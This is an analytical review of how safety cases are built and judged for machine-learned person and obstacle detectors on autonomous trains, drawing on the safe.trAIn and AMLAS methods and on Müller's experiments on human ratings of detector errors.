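*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) makes the argument in more detail. Radar works well in bad weather but can respond to irrelevant metal objects, while a camera is unlikely to make that mistake but performs worse in bad weather. Fog, heavy rain and snow affect both cameras and lidar, but the camera may miss an object, while the lidar may report one that isn't there because its light reflects off particles in the air. This difference would make joint misses less likely but false alarms more likely.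 A lidar may still miss a person in fog, so a developer would have to measure how often it does so when the camera fails too. *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026), a survey of fixed detectors, reports that sensor performance can vary significantly with the weather and the type of object.

Some faults lie outside the sensors themselves. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes how frozen images or delays can corrupt data before the software combines it. Poor calibration can shift the apparent position of objects even when every sensor appears to work normally. On a train, either fault could make the system place a person beside the track instead of on it. An error in the digital map could cause the same mistake in every channel that uses the map, whatever its sensor.

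Peleska and colleagues acknowledge that EN 50129 accepts redundancy only as protection against random hardware faults, so the standard does not cover a badly trained network. They turn to two newer standards, ANSI/UL 4600 and ISO 21448, to fill this gap. But they still use a rule from EN 50129 to argue that the design need not detect three simultaneous faults. That rule is hard to apply when the recognition software fails in all three modules for the same reason.

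### Which trains the authors think could be approved

In 2022, Haxthausen and colleagues concluded that autonomous freight trains, metros and trams could be certified, but high-speed passenger trains could not. The 2023 report repeats this conclusion for freight trains and metros. Both publications describe the analysis as a thought experiment on a proposed design, and no authority has approved a train on this basis.

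Haxthausen and colleagues write that obstacle detection can be expected to work reliably only up to 120 km/h. Gleirscher and colleagues give a narrower reason for this limit. They cite a 2021 review by Ristić-Durrant, Franke and Michels and say that nobody had published reliable failure probabilities for camera-based detection on faster trains. The limit therefore reflects the evidence available at the time, not a physical boundary. It is also generous, because a train that slows by 1 metre per second every second needs about 556 metres to stop from 120 km/h, more than twice the median distance at which drivers noticed a person by day in German field trials.

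Since 2023, developers have gained more railway images and a shared benchmark, RAIL-BENCH, but its single-image scores don't give a miss rate per approach at a given speed. Researchers could look for joint misses, where the sensors miss the same person, in the multi-sensor recordings of OSDaR23 and OSDaR26. But even if each of OSDaR23's 45 sequences contained one independent encounter and there were no joint misses, the 3/*n* rule would only put the joint miss rate below 1 in 15 encounters.

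AutomatedTrain's 2026 demonstration at up to 40 km/h doesn't test the limit either, since the project planned no safety functions based on machine learning. DSB's order for Copenhagen falls outside the paper's categories, because its driverless suburban trains will carry passengers on an open network. The paper's reason for accepting 10⁻⁷, that a freight train endangers few people, doesn't apply to a full passenger train that an obstacle could derail. If the stricter target of 10⁻⁹ applied, the three-module design would still meet it in theory, but only if fewer than about one in 200,000 of a module's misses had a cause that made the other two miss as well.

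## Building the safety case for a learned detector

The Bremen calculation gives a very low hazard rate only if its assumptions hold, most importantly that the three modules rarely miss the same person. Before approval, a developer has to write down such assumptions and support them with evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Nobody has settled what a safety case should contain when the equipment has learned its task from images. The October 2026 survey *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection in Railway Systems* reports that railways still have no standardized way to certify such models.

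### What a safety case contains

The developer starts with a claim about the whole system, for example that a detector is safe enough for a certain regional line in daylight at up to 100 km/h. This is too broad to test directly, so the developer keeps splitting it into smaller claims until a test report, a calculation or a review can support each one. Engineers often draw the result as a tree in goal structuring notation (GSN). *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) explains that the tree contains the claims, called goals, the strategy for splitting them, the conditions in which they apply, the assumptions behind them and the evidence.

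The claim that the detector finds people in rain could rest on two smaller claims: that the test images are typical of rain on this line, and that the detector misses no more than an agreed share of the people in them. A test report can support the claim about misses, but supporting the claim about the images requires knowledge of the line. An assessor who sees that the images show nothing heavier than drizzle can reject the argument, even if the detector found everyone in them.

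Developers of ordinary software check that their tests have run all of the code. In *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, Thomas and Conrad (2025) explain that a single random image can run most of a neural network's code, so high code coverage shows almost nothing about which people the network will detect. They expect careful development to give a learned component only a low level of safety integrity. The surrounding system has to provide the rest, for example through a second channel or a check against a map.

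### The safe.trAIn project and its list of concerns

The safe.trAIn project, which ran from January 2022 to March 2025, tried to build such a safety case for a driverless regional train. According to Thomas and Conrad, it considered a 1 per cent probability of failure on demand appropriate, meaning that the detector may fail one in every hundred times the train needs it. By the 3/*n* rule, 300 independent encounters without a miss would support this figure with 95 per cent confidence. But at two encounters a day, a detector that only just met the 1 per cent figure would have a hazard rate thousands of times higher than the EU's target. The figure therefore makes sense only if dangerous encounters are much rarer than two a day, or if drivers would do no better.

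Most of the project's argument concerns known weaknesses of machine learning, which it calls AI safety concerns. Zeller and Schnitzer of Siemens describe the method, the Landscape of AI Safety Concerns. It has four steps:

1. A team of AI specialists, safety engineers and railway experts lists the concerns that apply to the train.
2. The team breaks each concern down into goals for this particular train.
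3. For each goal, it writes a verifiable requirement, a statement that evidence can show to be true or false. Many of these contain a threshold.
4. The developers produce the evidence at the appropriate stage of development. If the detector fails a requirement, they improve it and measure again.

The project's list has 22 concerns. The table groups them by the main kind of evidence that Zeller and Schnitzer propose.

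| Evidence | Concerns |
|---|---|
| Tests and measurements on the model | Learning the training images too closely or too loosely; lack of explainability; lack of robustness |
| Measurements on the data | Discriminative bias; inaccurate labels; too few examples of some situations; poor division into training and test data |
| Reviews and documents | Inadequate description of the operational design domain (ODD); poorly planned performance requirements; insufficient documentation; untrustworthy data sources; poor understanding of the data; poor design choices; too little transparency |
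| Integration tests and trials | Hardware problems; integration problems; problems with operational data |
| No sufficient evidence in the project | Gap between synthetic and real data; unreliability in corner cases; uncertainty; data drift |
| None, because the project considered the concern irrelevant | Concept drift |

Concept drift occurs when the things a detector has to recognise change over time. Zeller and Schnitzer dismiss it because human beings will not evolve during the life of a train. They are right about that, but what people wear, carry and ride on may change a good deal in thirty years.

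*Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* (Zeller, Waschulzik and colleagues, 2023) sets out the development cycle that produces the project's evidence. Developers check the data before training and test the trained network by itself. They then test it with the rest of the software in simulation, and again on the computer that the train will carry. On real track, the detector first runs in shadow mode, where it receives live images but can't operate the brakes. It controls the train in trials only after this stage. An independent assessor examines the safety case before the train enters service, and monitoring in service supplies data for the next version.

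### Lack of robustness, from concern to evidence

A detector is robust if it keeps working when conditions change. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to robustness. Four of its five authors are also from Siemens. Its example is the track detector, a network that labels each pixel of a camera image as track or not track. The train needs these labels to determine whether a person is inside its profile.

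The concern plainly applies, because a train will meet heavy rain and carry dust on its lens. Schnitzer and colleagues break it down into these goals:

- The detector does not need protection against deliberate attacks.
- It works well enough in the difficult conditions that the ODD specifies.
- A search for unknown weaknesses has found none.

An attacker could try to confuse the network by altering the images or placing a pattern in view. The project judged such attacks unlikely enough to leave out of its risk analysis. The requirement is therefore a written argument, approved by a team with expertise in safety, AI and railways. The argument is plausible, since a person who wants to endanger a train has simpler ways to do it, but it depends on a guess about attackers that no test of the detector could confirm.

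For the goal on difficult conditions, the team derives a list from the ODD: sensor noise, bad light, dirt or damage on the lens, bad weather, partly hidden track, and geometric changes to the image. It then makes a set of test images *D*ᵢ for each condition *i*, mainly by altering real images. Changing the brightness and contrast, for example, imitates different light. The requirement is

*P*(*D*ᵢ) ≥ *v*ᵢ for every condition *i*,

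where *P* is the detector's score and *v*ᵢ is the threshold for that condition. The score here is the intersection over union (IoU), calculated from the pixels that the detector and the annotators marked as track. The threshold should reflect how likely and how severe the condition is.

Schnitzer and colleagues give no values, so suppose the team requires an IoU of 0.85 with droplets on the lens and 0.80 in heavy rain. The detector scores 0.88 and 0.74. It passes with droplets and fails in rain, so the developers add rainy images and retrain it. They have to repeat both tests, because retraining may have changed the result with droplets. A good score in one condition can't make up for a bad one in another, which is an advantage over a single average.

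The list doesn't automatically cover conditions that occur together, such as rain at dusk with a dirty lens. It would help to divide the ODD into many small sets of conditions and specify and test each one, an existing proposal that Thomas and Conrad recommend. This makes gaps easier to see but multiplies the number of images needed.

To find unknown weaknesses, engineers look for conditions not on the list that make the detector perform worse. They collect examples in a separate test set with its own threshold. Passing this test shows only that the detector can cope with the conditions the engineers thought to try.

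Zeller and Schnitzer list robustness among the concerns that existing methods can adequately address. However, most of the images in the robustness tests are partly artificial, and the project could not resolve its concern about the gap between synthetic and real data. A detector might work in simulated rain but fail in real rain. The evidence on robustness therefore can't be stronger than the evidence that the altered images resemble real ones.

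### Where people decide

Ideally, the team would calculate each threshold from the safety target for the whole train, but nobody knows how to do this for the track detector. On straight, level track visible from 10 metres ahead to the horizon, the part beyond 100 metres makes up only about 1 per cent of the track's pixels. A detector that found no track beyond 100 metres could therefore still have an IoU of about 0.99, although a train at 70 km/h needs much more than 100 metres to stop. Raising the threshold from 0.85 to 0.95 would not reveal this fault.

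Schnitzer and colleagues warn that fixed thresholds for one component can create a false sense of confidence. They want safety, AI and railway experts to discuss the evidence and record why they find it adequate. These experts could, for example, decide to measure the overlap separately at each distance. This would be a better test, but they would still have to choose the distances and the limits.

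People also interpret measurements that have no simple pass mark. Zeller and Schnitzer mention QI2, a tool that checks the quality of training data. It produces three-dimensional histograms of how linear or non-linear the data are locally, and experts have to decide whether the plots show a problem.

People also have to judge the metrics as a set. Fraunhofer IKS led a review of whether the project's metrics covered trustworthiness, explainability and safety performance. Experts and the developers of the metrics assessed how much the measurements overlapped, since five similar ones may provide little more information than one. The project started with very few metrics for explainability.

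For other concerns, the evidence consists of documents and reviewers' approval. Schnitzer and colleagues suggest that at least *n* independent experts approve the reasons for the network's design, with *n* depending on how critical the application is. They also suggest that people check more than *x* per cent of the labels. They do not give values for *n* or *x*.

The labelling rules need the same care, because one annotator may mark only the metal rails as track while another includes everything between and around them. Schnitzer and colleagues want annotators to pass a test on the rules. Developers can measure the effect of labelling errors by training the same network once on accurate labels and once on deliberately altered ones. They must still decide how large a difference in the results is acceptable.

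Document reviews can find gaps in a safety case. Europe's Rail's *D8.3 Safety analysis for ATO functions* (2025), an analysis of automatic train operation, gained an annex in response to comments a year after its first issue, according to its revision history. The annex links functions, requirements and hazards so that readers can check that each hazard has a requirement. Such a review can show whether the argument has the parts it needs, but not whether a network detects people in the dark.

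### Why automation leaves these decisions in place

Software that learns from data needs more frequent updates than conventional railway software. Zeller and colleagues give three reasons: operators discover faults in service, the surroundings change, and new rules may require new tests. Railways traditionally update safety-critical software at intervals of months or years because reassessing it takes so long. The safe.trAIn partners therefore automated much of the testing. When developers change the data or the network, a computer can repeat the measurements and add the results to the safety case.

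This saves time, prevents developers from forgetting a test and records which version produced which result. But the computer only checks whether 0.88 is greater than 0.85. People chose the 0.85, the metric, the conditions and the test images, and the computer will repeat any mistake in those choices for every new version. Zeller and Schnitzer also point out that the computer can generate part of the documentation but not the evidence that comes from reviews.

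Frequent testing also makes it more likely that an inadequate version will pass by luck. If developers test 20 inadequate versions, each with a 5 per cent chance of passing, and the results are independent, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one passes. The developers may then release that version in good faith. To guard against this, the York researchers want a separate set of verification images that the development team never sees, and they test a network on those images only after the team considers the network ready. Somebody has to protect the images and decide when repeated use has made them unsuitable.

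### What safe.trAIn could not show

Zeller and Schnitzer report four concerns that the project could not show were under control. They first say that all four lack a sufficient method or metric, but their explanations describe two different situations.

Schnitzer and colleagues know of no adequate method yet for addressing the gap between synthetic and real data. They propose comparing the detector's scores on real and synthetic images, and checking whether both kinds activate the network's artificial neurons in similar patterns. The project developed this argument in theory but could not demonstrate it. The approach is also circular, because checking synthetic images of a rare situation requires real images of the same situation.

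There is also no proven solution for corner cases, which are unusual situations within the ODD, such as a person lying between the rails under a blanket. Developers would need a way to find these cases before approval, and the train would need a reliable way to recognise scenes unlike those in its training data. Fraunhofer IKS developed PROWL, which flags objects outside the ODD without labelled examples of them. The project worked on part of the problem, but Zeller and Schnitzer do not consider it solved.

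The safe.trAIn project did not address uncertainty, so its work is not evidence that the problem can't be solved. The detector's output may be uncertain because conditions lie outside its operational design domain, because the image contains too little information, or because its training left gaps. A safety case would have to deal with each of these and include reliable monitoring in service.

Data drift is a similar problem. The images a detector receives may slowly change as cameras age or trees grow, and its performance may fall. Zeller and Schnitzer say that published methods can detect such changes but that the project had not applied them to its train. The methods may be harder to use than this suggests, because the detector's log doesn't record what the detector misses.

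An approval authority would find a gap in the safety case either way. A follow-up project could start by trying existing methods for uncertainty and drift, but the other two concerns need new research. Siemens has an interest in approval, so its employees' frank account of what failed is more convincing than their claim that existing methods are enough for most of the other concerns.

Nobody has tested that claim in a real approval. The project produced an example safety case for a limited set of functions. According to Fraunhofer IKS, the TÜV testing companies prepared a conceptual assessment of it, but they were partners in the project. Schnitzer and colleagues acknowledge that addressing every concern would not give a probability of harm. The developer would still have to calculate the hazard rate, with the difficulties that shared causes create.

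### AMLAS, the method from York

Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), a method developed by researchers at the University of York, starts instead with the hazards of the whole vehicle. Paterson and colleagues describe six stages: defining the learned component's role, setting its requirements, preparing the data, training, verification, and installation in the vehicle. Each stage has a template in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) for the matching part of the safety case.

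Their example is a car that must recognise stop signs. They derive requirements for the detector from the car's speed and brakes, and the number of signs it may safely miss. The detector must find a stop sign within 80 metres in 95 per cent of images, place it within 1.2 metres of its true position, and report a sign that isn't there in less than 1 per cent of images. At ten images a second, the last limit would still allow a false sign about every ten seconds, so software downstream of the detector has to combine many images before the car brakes.

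The next stage turns these requirements into one that developers can test, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. A detector can meet this threshold and still fail the original requirements. If it finds 91 per cent of the signs with no false alarms, its average precision is 0.91, but it misses 9 per cent of the signs, when the original requirement allows only 5. Paterson and colleagues say that the developer must show that the threshold satisfies the original requirements, and they recommend expert review or simulation to check this. In this case, a reviewer would have to reject the threshold or add a separate limit on misses.

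The detector must also reach 0.90 in rain, fog, glare and darkness, and when the sign is partly hidden or damaged. For fog, the York researchers add increasing amounts of simulated fog until the score drops too low. In their illustration, this happens at 0.5 on an artificial scale. The requirement holds if normal operation never brings fog that dense, but someone still has to work out what 0.5 means in metres of visibility.

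Zeller and Schnitzer find AMLAS too general because it does not assume any particular weakness of AI. They also cite a published safety case for a car's pedestrian braking system, built with AMLAS. Even with a very narrow ODD, the argument became huge, and it was unclear whether it was complete. Still, safe.trAIn used AMLAS as one basis for its own development cycle, and the methods complement each other well. AMLAS links each requirement to a hazard, which would give the experts at safe.trAIn a firmer basis for their thresholds. AMLAS users, in turn, could use the list of concerns to find weaknesses that an analysis of the vehicle might overlook.

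Paterson and colleagues leave several questions open, including how to define precise metrics for safety requirements and how to justify the choice of data. Researchers have applied the method to systems including a wildfire alarm and software that recommends sepsis treatment, but the stop-sign case is only an illustration.

### The railway case in SAFEXPLAIN

SAFEXPLAIN, an EU project that ran from October 2022 to 2025, studied learned software for cars, spacecraft and trains. Its *Moving from automated trains to autonomous trains* (2023) describes the railway case, led by the Spanish research centre Ikerlan. The system was meant to detect people and obstacles on the track or blocking the train doors. Ikerlan simulated the inputs and outputs to avoid buying costly equipment. The project's researchers hoped that explanations of the network's behaviour would help convince certification authorities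 that developers had trained it properly.

CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, the project's official account up to March 2024, describes different system designs depending on whether the learned software only supplies extra information, intervenes in managing safety, or performs the safety function itself. The researchers also developed checks on whether a result can be trusted. These test for three problems: input unlike the training data, such as a dog when the network has learned only people; unreliable results even on familiar input; and images with too little information, for instance because objects overlap. These checks address much the same kinds of uncertainty that safe.trAIn left out.

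Railway results would therefore be valuable, but the official account contains none. By March 2024 the researchers had moved the case studies onto the intended computer and built a simpler example to prepare for them. SAFEXPLAIN (2025) later published a catalogue of test scenarios that includes the railway case. AIKO, the company that led the space case, says the project validated its tools in all three fields. That claim comes from a project partner, and validating a tool is different from showing how rarely a detector misses someone.

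### Can a list of concerns ever be complete?

The obvious objection to safe.trAIn's method is that nobody can prove a list of concerns is complete. If there is a 23rd concern, a detector could meet every requirement and still miss people for a reason the team never considered. Zeller and Schnitzer similarly object that it is unclear whether Roßbach's test method leads to a complete safety case.

Schnitzer and colleagues' list of concerns may be incomplete, but they argue that it reflects the state of the art and is comparable with established ways of identifying hazards. They say a team should add to it when a project reveals something new. They also accept that breaking a concern down into goals can leave something out, but note that every safety case built from the top down has this problem.

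This is a reasonable defence, since the EU's risk assessment also begins with experts listing the hazards they can foresee. The comparison is weaker on experience, because lists of hazards for brakes and signals draw on many decades of accidents, while learned detectors have almost no service record on open lines. Paterson and colleagues describe an AI system for diagnosing prostate cancer whose developers had to reconsider their hazard analysis after it went into clinical use, because of dangers that nobody had identified during design. One was that the system correctly found cancer but marked too little of the tissue.

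An incomplete list is less dangerous if the train slows down or stops when it detects an unfamiliar situation. The safe.trAIn cycle includes monitoring for this, but the monitoring has to recognise unfamiliar scenes, estimate the detector's uncertainty and detect drift, and the project did not show that it could do any of these reliably. Until someone does, an operator would have to limit the harm from unforeseen misses in other ways, for example by running trains more slowly or fencing off more of the line.

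## How people rate a person detector, and what changes their ratings

A safety case relies on people's judgement at many points, including when they look at a detector's results and decide how good they are. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), Romy Müller, an engineering psychologist at TU Dresden, describes three experiments in which lay people rated a person detector on railway images. The position of a person the detector missed changed their ratings more than any other factor, although Müller had told them that the detector could not judge danger.

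The rail research centre DZSF paid for the experiments as part of XRAISE, a project on explainable AI in railway safety assessment. According to TU Dresden (2023), the project runs from 2024 to 2026 and involves AI and railway experts from research and practice.

### What the participants saw and did

Each experiment had 33 new participants from the university's volunteer pool, with an average age of about 28. They first watched a video of about two and a half minutes, in which Müller explained that the detector's only task was to find everyone and not mistake objects for people. It could not assess risks, such as whether somebody might step onto the track.

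The participants then worked through 48 sequences of ten still images from the OSDaR23 and RailGoerl24 datasets. The OSDaR23 scenes show ordinary passengers at stations, and the RailGoerl24 scenes show people in a railway yard, some crossing the tracks or lying on them. Each image contained between 1 and 15 people. The train was moving in about a quarter of the sequences.

No real detector took part. Müller placed the marks by hand, with a transparent red ellipse over each person whom the detector had supposedly found. The ellipses had soft edges so that participants would not judge how neatly they fitted. In Experiment 1, each sequence had one of three kinds of result:

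- **Perfect detection:** every person had a mark in every image.
- **Hard-to-see misses:** the detector missed one or more people who were small, low in contrast, partly hidden or in an unusual posture.
- **Obvious misses:** the detector missed people who were in plain view.

The sequences formed 16 sets of three similar scenes, such as three different people lying on the track. From each set, every participant saw one scene with each kind of result. Müller varied which scene went with which result between participants, so that no kind of result got all the easy scenes.

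For every sequence, participants watched the ten images and then rated the detector on each one. They then watched a replay, rated the sequence as a whole and wrote down their reasons. For both kinds of rating, they answered the question "How well has the AI done its job?" on a scale from 0 ("very poorly") to 100 ("very well"). Each experiment produced 1,584 ratings of whole sequences, and the scores below are averages of these unless they refer to single images.

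### Hard-to-see and obvious misses

In Experiment 1, perfect detection scored 95.0, misses of people who were hard to see scored 66.2, and misses of people in plain view scored 53.9. The rating fell by 28.8 points when the detector missed someone hard to see, and by only another 12.3 when the person was in plain view. (The paper's text once gives 53.0 for the last score, but its table gives 53.9, which fits the reported difference of 12.3 points.)

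Participants might have been strict about the hard-to-see misses because these people weren't really hard for a human to see. Most of us easily recognise someone half hidden behind a post. Müller checked this by dividing the hard-to-see misses into three levels of difficulty. The easiest scored 56.4, the intermediate ones 73.2 and the hardest 69.9. Difficulty affected the ratings, but even missing someone who was barely visible lowered the rating by about 25 points.

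People seem to judge what software should be able to see by what they can see themselves. Müller cites a study by Heuer and Breiter (2020), which found that people consider how understandable an error is when they judge image-classification software. This is partly reasonable, because a detector that misses a clearly visible person has failed even though the image contained enough information, which suggests a fault in the network. But a train does just as much harm if it hits a person who was behind a bush, so for safety, the difficulty of detecting someone doesn't excuse missing them.

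When the detector made no mistakes, participants rated it about 95 whether the images contained one person or more than eight. They commonly started from the full score and subtracted points for mistakes. These ratings therefore don't show whether a detector can handle very difficult scenes or has only been tested on easy ones. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) reports a similar imbalance in trust. An automated aid's failures changed people's trust considerably more than its successes did, even when 12 of 40 trials were failures.

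### Where the missed person was

Müller sorted the people the detector missed by their distance from the train and whether they were inside its profile. The table shows the scores for hard-to-see misses, which appeared in all three experiments.

| Position of the missed person | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the profile, under 40 m away | 36.3 | 38.3 | 44.8 |
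| In the profile, 40 to 80 m | 56.9 | 53.4 | 60.4 |
| In the profile, over 80 m | 62.3 | 56.6 | 67.7 |
| Outside the profile, under 40 m | 68.6 | 68.5 | 75.0 |
| Outside the profile, 40 to 80 m | 76.5 | 77.8 | 82.0 |
| Outside the profile, over 80 m | 81.9 | 80.1 | 84.9 |

In Experiment 1, the highest and lowest scores differed by 45.6 points, more than the 41.1-point gap between perfect detection and obvious misses. A detector that missed a distant person outside the profile scored only 13 points below a perfect one.

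Distance also affects how easy a person is to see, so visibility could explain part of the gap. But the profile mattered even among people at similar distances. In all three experiments, missing someone within 40 metres scored 30 to 32 points lower if they were in the profile than if they were outside it.

For obvious misses, only whether the person was inside the profile made a reliable difference. These misses scored about 45 inside it and about 65 outside, whatever the distance. Within 40 metres and inside the profile, obvious misses scored higher (44.9) than hard-to-see ones (36.3), which reverses the overall pattern. Müller analysed the two kinds of miss separately and did not test this difference, which may come from the choice of scenes. For example, a person lying across the rails is hard to recognise but in great danger, and participants apparently cared more about the danger.

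Participants' sense of danger only partly matches how trains brake. Even if firm braking (1 metre per second squared) begins at once, a train can stop within 80 metres only if it is travelling at about 46 km/h or less. At higher speeds, failing to detect a person more than 80 metres away can mean the train doesn't stop in time. Yet participants were much more lenient about these misses than about misses directly in front of the train. Their leniency is understandable in a yard scene with a stationary camera, but it would be a poor guide to safety on a main line.

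### Brief misses, long misses and groups

The number of images with a miss and the number of people in the scene also changed the ratings. These are again the scores for hard-to-see misses:

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss in 2 of the 10 images | 73.4 | 71.5 | 76.5 |
| Miss in 3 images | 65.6 | 61.7 | 68.4 |
| Miss in 4 to 9 images | 63.6 | 64.8 | 74.1 |
| Miss in all 10 images | 61.3 | 62.1 | 66.6 |
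| 1 person present | 57.4 | 50.9 | 61.7 |
| 2 to 4 people | 72.6 | 74.5 | 79.0 |
| 5 to 7 people | 75.9 | 77.9 | 82.2 |
| 8 or more people | 58.7 | 57.8 | 66.1 |

Participants rated the detector less harshly when it missed a person in two images than when the miss lasted longer. Among the longer misses, the number of images made no reliable difference. This is a serious weakness if the ratings are meant to reflect danger, because a brief miss only delays braking, while a lasting one can prevent it.

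In Experiment 1, obvious misses even scored higher when they lasted for all ten images (54.3) than for three (45.3), although the difference could be due to chance. A detector that finds someone and then loses them may seem stranger than one that never finds them. Participants mentioned such losses or fluctuations in 13.5 per cent of their written reasons. Müller selected the images by hand and the time between them varied, so three images don't represent a fixed number of seconds.

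Participants rated the detector much lower when it missed the only person present than when it missed someone in a small group. They apparently gave it credit for the people it did find. This makes sense as a measure of recall, which is 83 per cent when the detector finds five people out of six and zero when it misses the only one, but a missed person is in just as much danger in a group as alone.

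The scores fell again for groups of eight or more. Müller attributes this to the choice of scenes, because the sequences with large groups tended to show people in danger, for example crossing the tracks. The number of people had no effect on the ratings for perfect detection or, in Experiment 2, for false alarms.

### Rating a sequence or its images

Participants rated a whole sequence lower than the average of the scores they had just given its ten images. In Experiment 1, sequences with hard-to-see misses scored 66.2, while their single images averaged 74.5. For obvious misses, the figures were 53.9 and 69.0. With perfect detection, there was practically no difference.

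For example, suppose the detector misses a man in three of ten images. A participant gives 95 points to each of the seven images without a miss and 25 to each of the other three, an average of 74. When rating the whole sequence, the same participant may think mainly of the three misses and give it 60.

Later experiments confirmed the effect, with a gap for hard-to-see misses of 10.8 points in Experiment 2 and 7.2 in Experiment 3. If an authority required a minimum rating of 70, a detector with the scores from Experiment 1 or 2 would pass on the image ratings but fail on the sequence ratings, even though the same people judged the same marks.

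Both scores are imperfect. Averaging the single-image ratings lets high ratings offset low ones, even when the low ones are for images with the person on the track. The sequence rating gives more weight to misses, but participants hardly distinguished between three misses and ten. Participants also always rated the single images before the sequence, so people who rated only the sequence, without having looked for misses image by image, might respond differently.

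### False alarms in Experiments 2 and 3

In Experiment 2, Müller replaced the obvious misses with false alarms. The detector marked everyone correctly but also marked one object, such as a safety vest, a poster with people on it or a piece of railway equipment. Perfect detection scored 95.1, false alarms 78.8 and hard-to-see misses 65.3. (The journal version's table for this experiment mistakenly repeats most of the values from Experiment 1, but its text gives the correct averages.)

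Most of the difference in ratings between misses and false alarms came from missed people who were in danger. Many of the missed people were inside the train's profile, but only two of the 48 sequences had a falsely marked object there. When Müller compared only mistakes outside the profile, people rated misses lower than false alarms within 40 metres (68.5 against 77.8), but there was no reliable difference farther away.

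The experiment's scores therefore don't show how participants would have rated a detector that kept stopping the train for nothing, though these false alarms would trouble an operator most. A mark on a poster beside the track might not affect the train at all, but a mark on an empty stretch of track would make it brake.

In Experiment 1, some participants praised the detector for marking a tiny, distant dot that they could not yet recognise as a person. Müller had also expected that false alarms might make people more cautious about very sensitive detectors, but the possibility of false alarms in Experiment 2 had no noticeable effect on the scores for perfect detection or hard-to-see misses.

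In Experiment 3, perfect detection scored 95.8, hard-to-see misses 71.5, and sequences with both a miss and a false alarm 65.1. The table shows how many points lower each mistake scored than perfect detection in the same experiment.

| Mistake | Points lost |
|---|---|
| False alarm (Experiment 2) | 16.3 |
| Miss (Experiment 3) | 24.3 |
| Sum of the two | 40.6 |
| Both in the same sequence (Experiment 3) | 30.7 |

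The paper's text says a false alarm lowered the rating by 21.2 points, measured from 100. Measured from the 95.1 that participants gave perfect detection, the drop is 16.3 points. With either figure, a miss and a false alarm together lowered the rating by less than the sum of their separate effects. Once participants had seen a miss, a false alarm lowered the rating by only another 6.4 points. An overall score for a detector that makes both mistakes would therefore give a developer little information about its false alarms.

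Müller concludes that the other mistakes in an experiment did not influence how people rated hard-to-see misses. This is less certain for Experiment 3, where these misses scored 71.5, compared with 66.2 and 65.3 in the first two experiments. A rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations suggests that chance would produce a gap as large as that between Experiments 2 and 3 only about one time in 40. Participants may be a little more forgiving of a single mistake when they have just seen a detector make two at once.

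### Why earlier studies often found false alarms worse

Earlier research often found the opposite. According to Müller, several studies, including one by Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007), found that false alarms harmed people's performance and their trust in automation more than misses did.

Many such studies put people in the role of users. *Building Trust Profiles in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2023) describes a typical design, in which three groups of drivers in a simulator received requests to take over from an automated car. In the first group, all eight requests were justified. In the second, four of the eight were false alarms. The third group received no request in four of the eight situations that called for one.

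*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) describes two ways a user can respond to a warning system, compliance and reliance. Compliance means acting on an alarm, while reliance means turning to other tasks and trusting the system to report any problem. A user notices every false alarm but may never find out about a miss, especially when the object is hard to see.

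Müller's participants, by contrast, saw the original image next to the marked one, so they could find both misses and false alarms. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) found that the two kinds of mistake damaged trust about equally when both were easy to spot. The railway setting probably explains much of the remaining difference, because misses are so much more dangerous there.

The earlier findings may still apply to the same detector once it is in service. But a reviewer who compares images before approval may worry most about misses, while an operator who must deal with every needless stop may lose patience with false alarms. Müller cites Huegli and colleagues (2025), who studied airport security screeners, as evidence that a detector's mistakes can reduce people's performance without reducing their trust in it.

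### The reasons participants gave

Müller sorted the written reasons into 44 categories. In Experiment 1, participants mentioned correct detections in 62.5 per cent of trials and misses in 62.7 per cent. When they commented on the scene itself, they most often mentioned position, including the distance to the train (15.2 per cent of trials) and whether somebody was on the track (13.7 per cent). They mentioned danger in only 7.3 per cent of trials and what a person might do next in 0.9 per cent.

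These percentages include the third of trials in which the detector made no mistake. Even so, participants mentioned danger far less often than its effect on the scores would suggest. A reader of the written reasons alone might conclude that most participants had only counted misses. Some may have thought the danger too obvious to mention, or may not have realised how much it influenced them.

The drivers whom Müller and Schmidt interviewed used many more clues, including people's actions and state of mind. The lay participants may not have known which clues matter, or they may have ignored a person's behaviour because they assumed the detector couldn't interpret it. The second explanation is harder to accept, because Müller had also told them the detector couldn't assess danger, yet position still affected their ratings.

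A few of the reasons participants gave for their ratings contradict the instructions. A small group lowered the score when the detector marked people who were obviously not in danger, although it was supposed to mark everyone. Several others objected that it had not marked a dangerous object, such as a pram on the track. Some wanted a pram or a car to count as a person because somebody might be inside. That is partly fair, since a baby in a pram is a person, but a reviewer who rates this way could reward a false alarm and penalise a correct result.

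### Were they rating the wrong task?

Müller suggests that participants may have judged how well the detector would help to avoid collisions, rather than its narrower task of finding people. Müller and Klausing (2026), in *When more precision is worse*, link this to substitution bias, the tendency to answer an easier question in place of a difficult one. It is easier to see that a man on the track is about to be hit than to judge how well a network recognises people in general.

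In the conclusion of the journal version, *How Humans Evaluate AI Systems for Person Detection in Automatic Train Operation* (2025), Müller also offers the more favourable interpretation that people find objects and assess danger together rather than in separate steps. They can't easily rate one without considering the other, and future AI systems might benefit from connecting the two in the same way.

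The instructions give this view some support. The video said that the study was about how people evaluate the *safety* of AI systems, and the instructions, as described, did not say that every miss should count equally. A participant could understand that the detector only finds people and still think, as many safety engineers would, that missing a man on the track is worse than missing a man on the platform.

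However, reviewers who are lenient about missed people outside the profile may overlook a weakness that could kill someone on the track. A detector that only finds people doesn't take the track's position into account, so if it misses a woman in a dark coat on the platform, it may well miss her between the rails in similar light. Since ordinary footage rarely shows people on the track, developers can learn most from the misses outside the profile.

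The favourable interpretation also fits poorly with the other results. Someone carefully assessing collision risk would distinguish between a person missed in three images and one missed in all ten, and would worry about a miss at a distance where the train could still stop. The participants' ratings are therefore a poor measure of both detection and danger, and mainly reflect how alarming the missed person's position looks.

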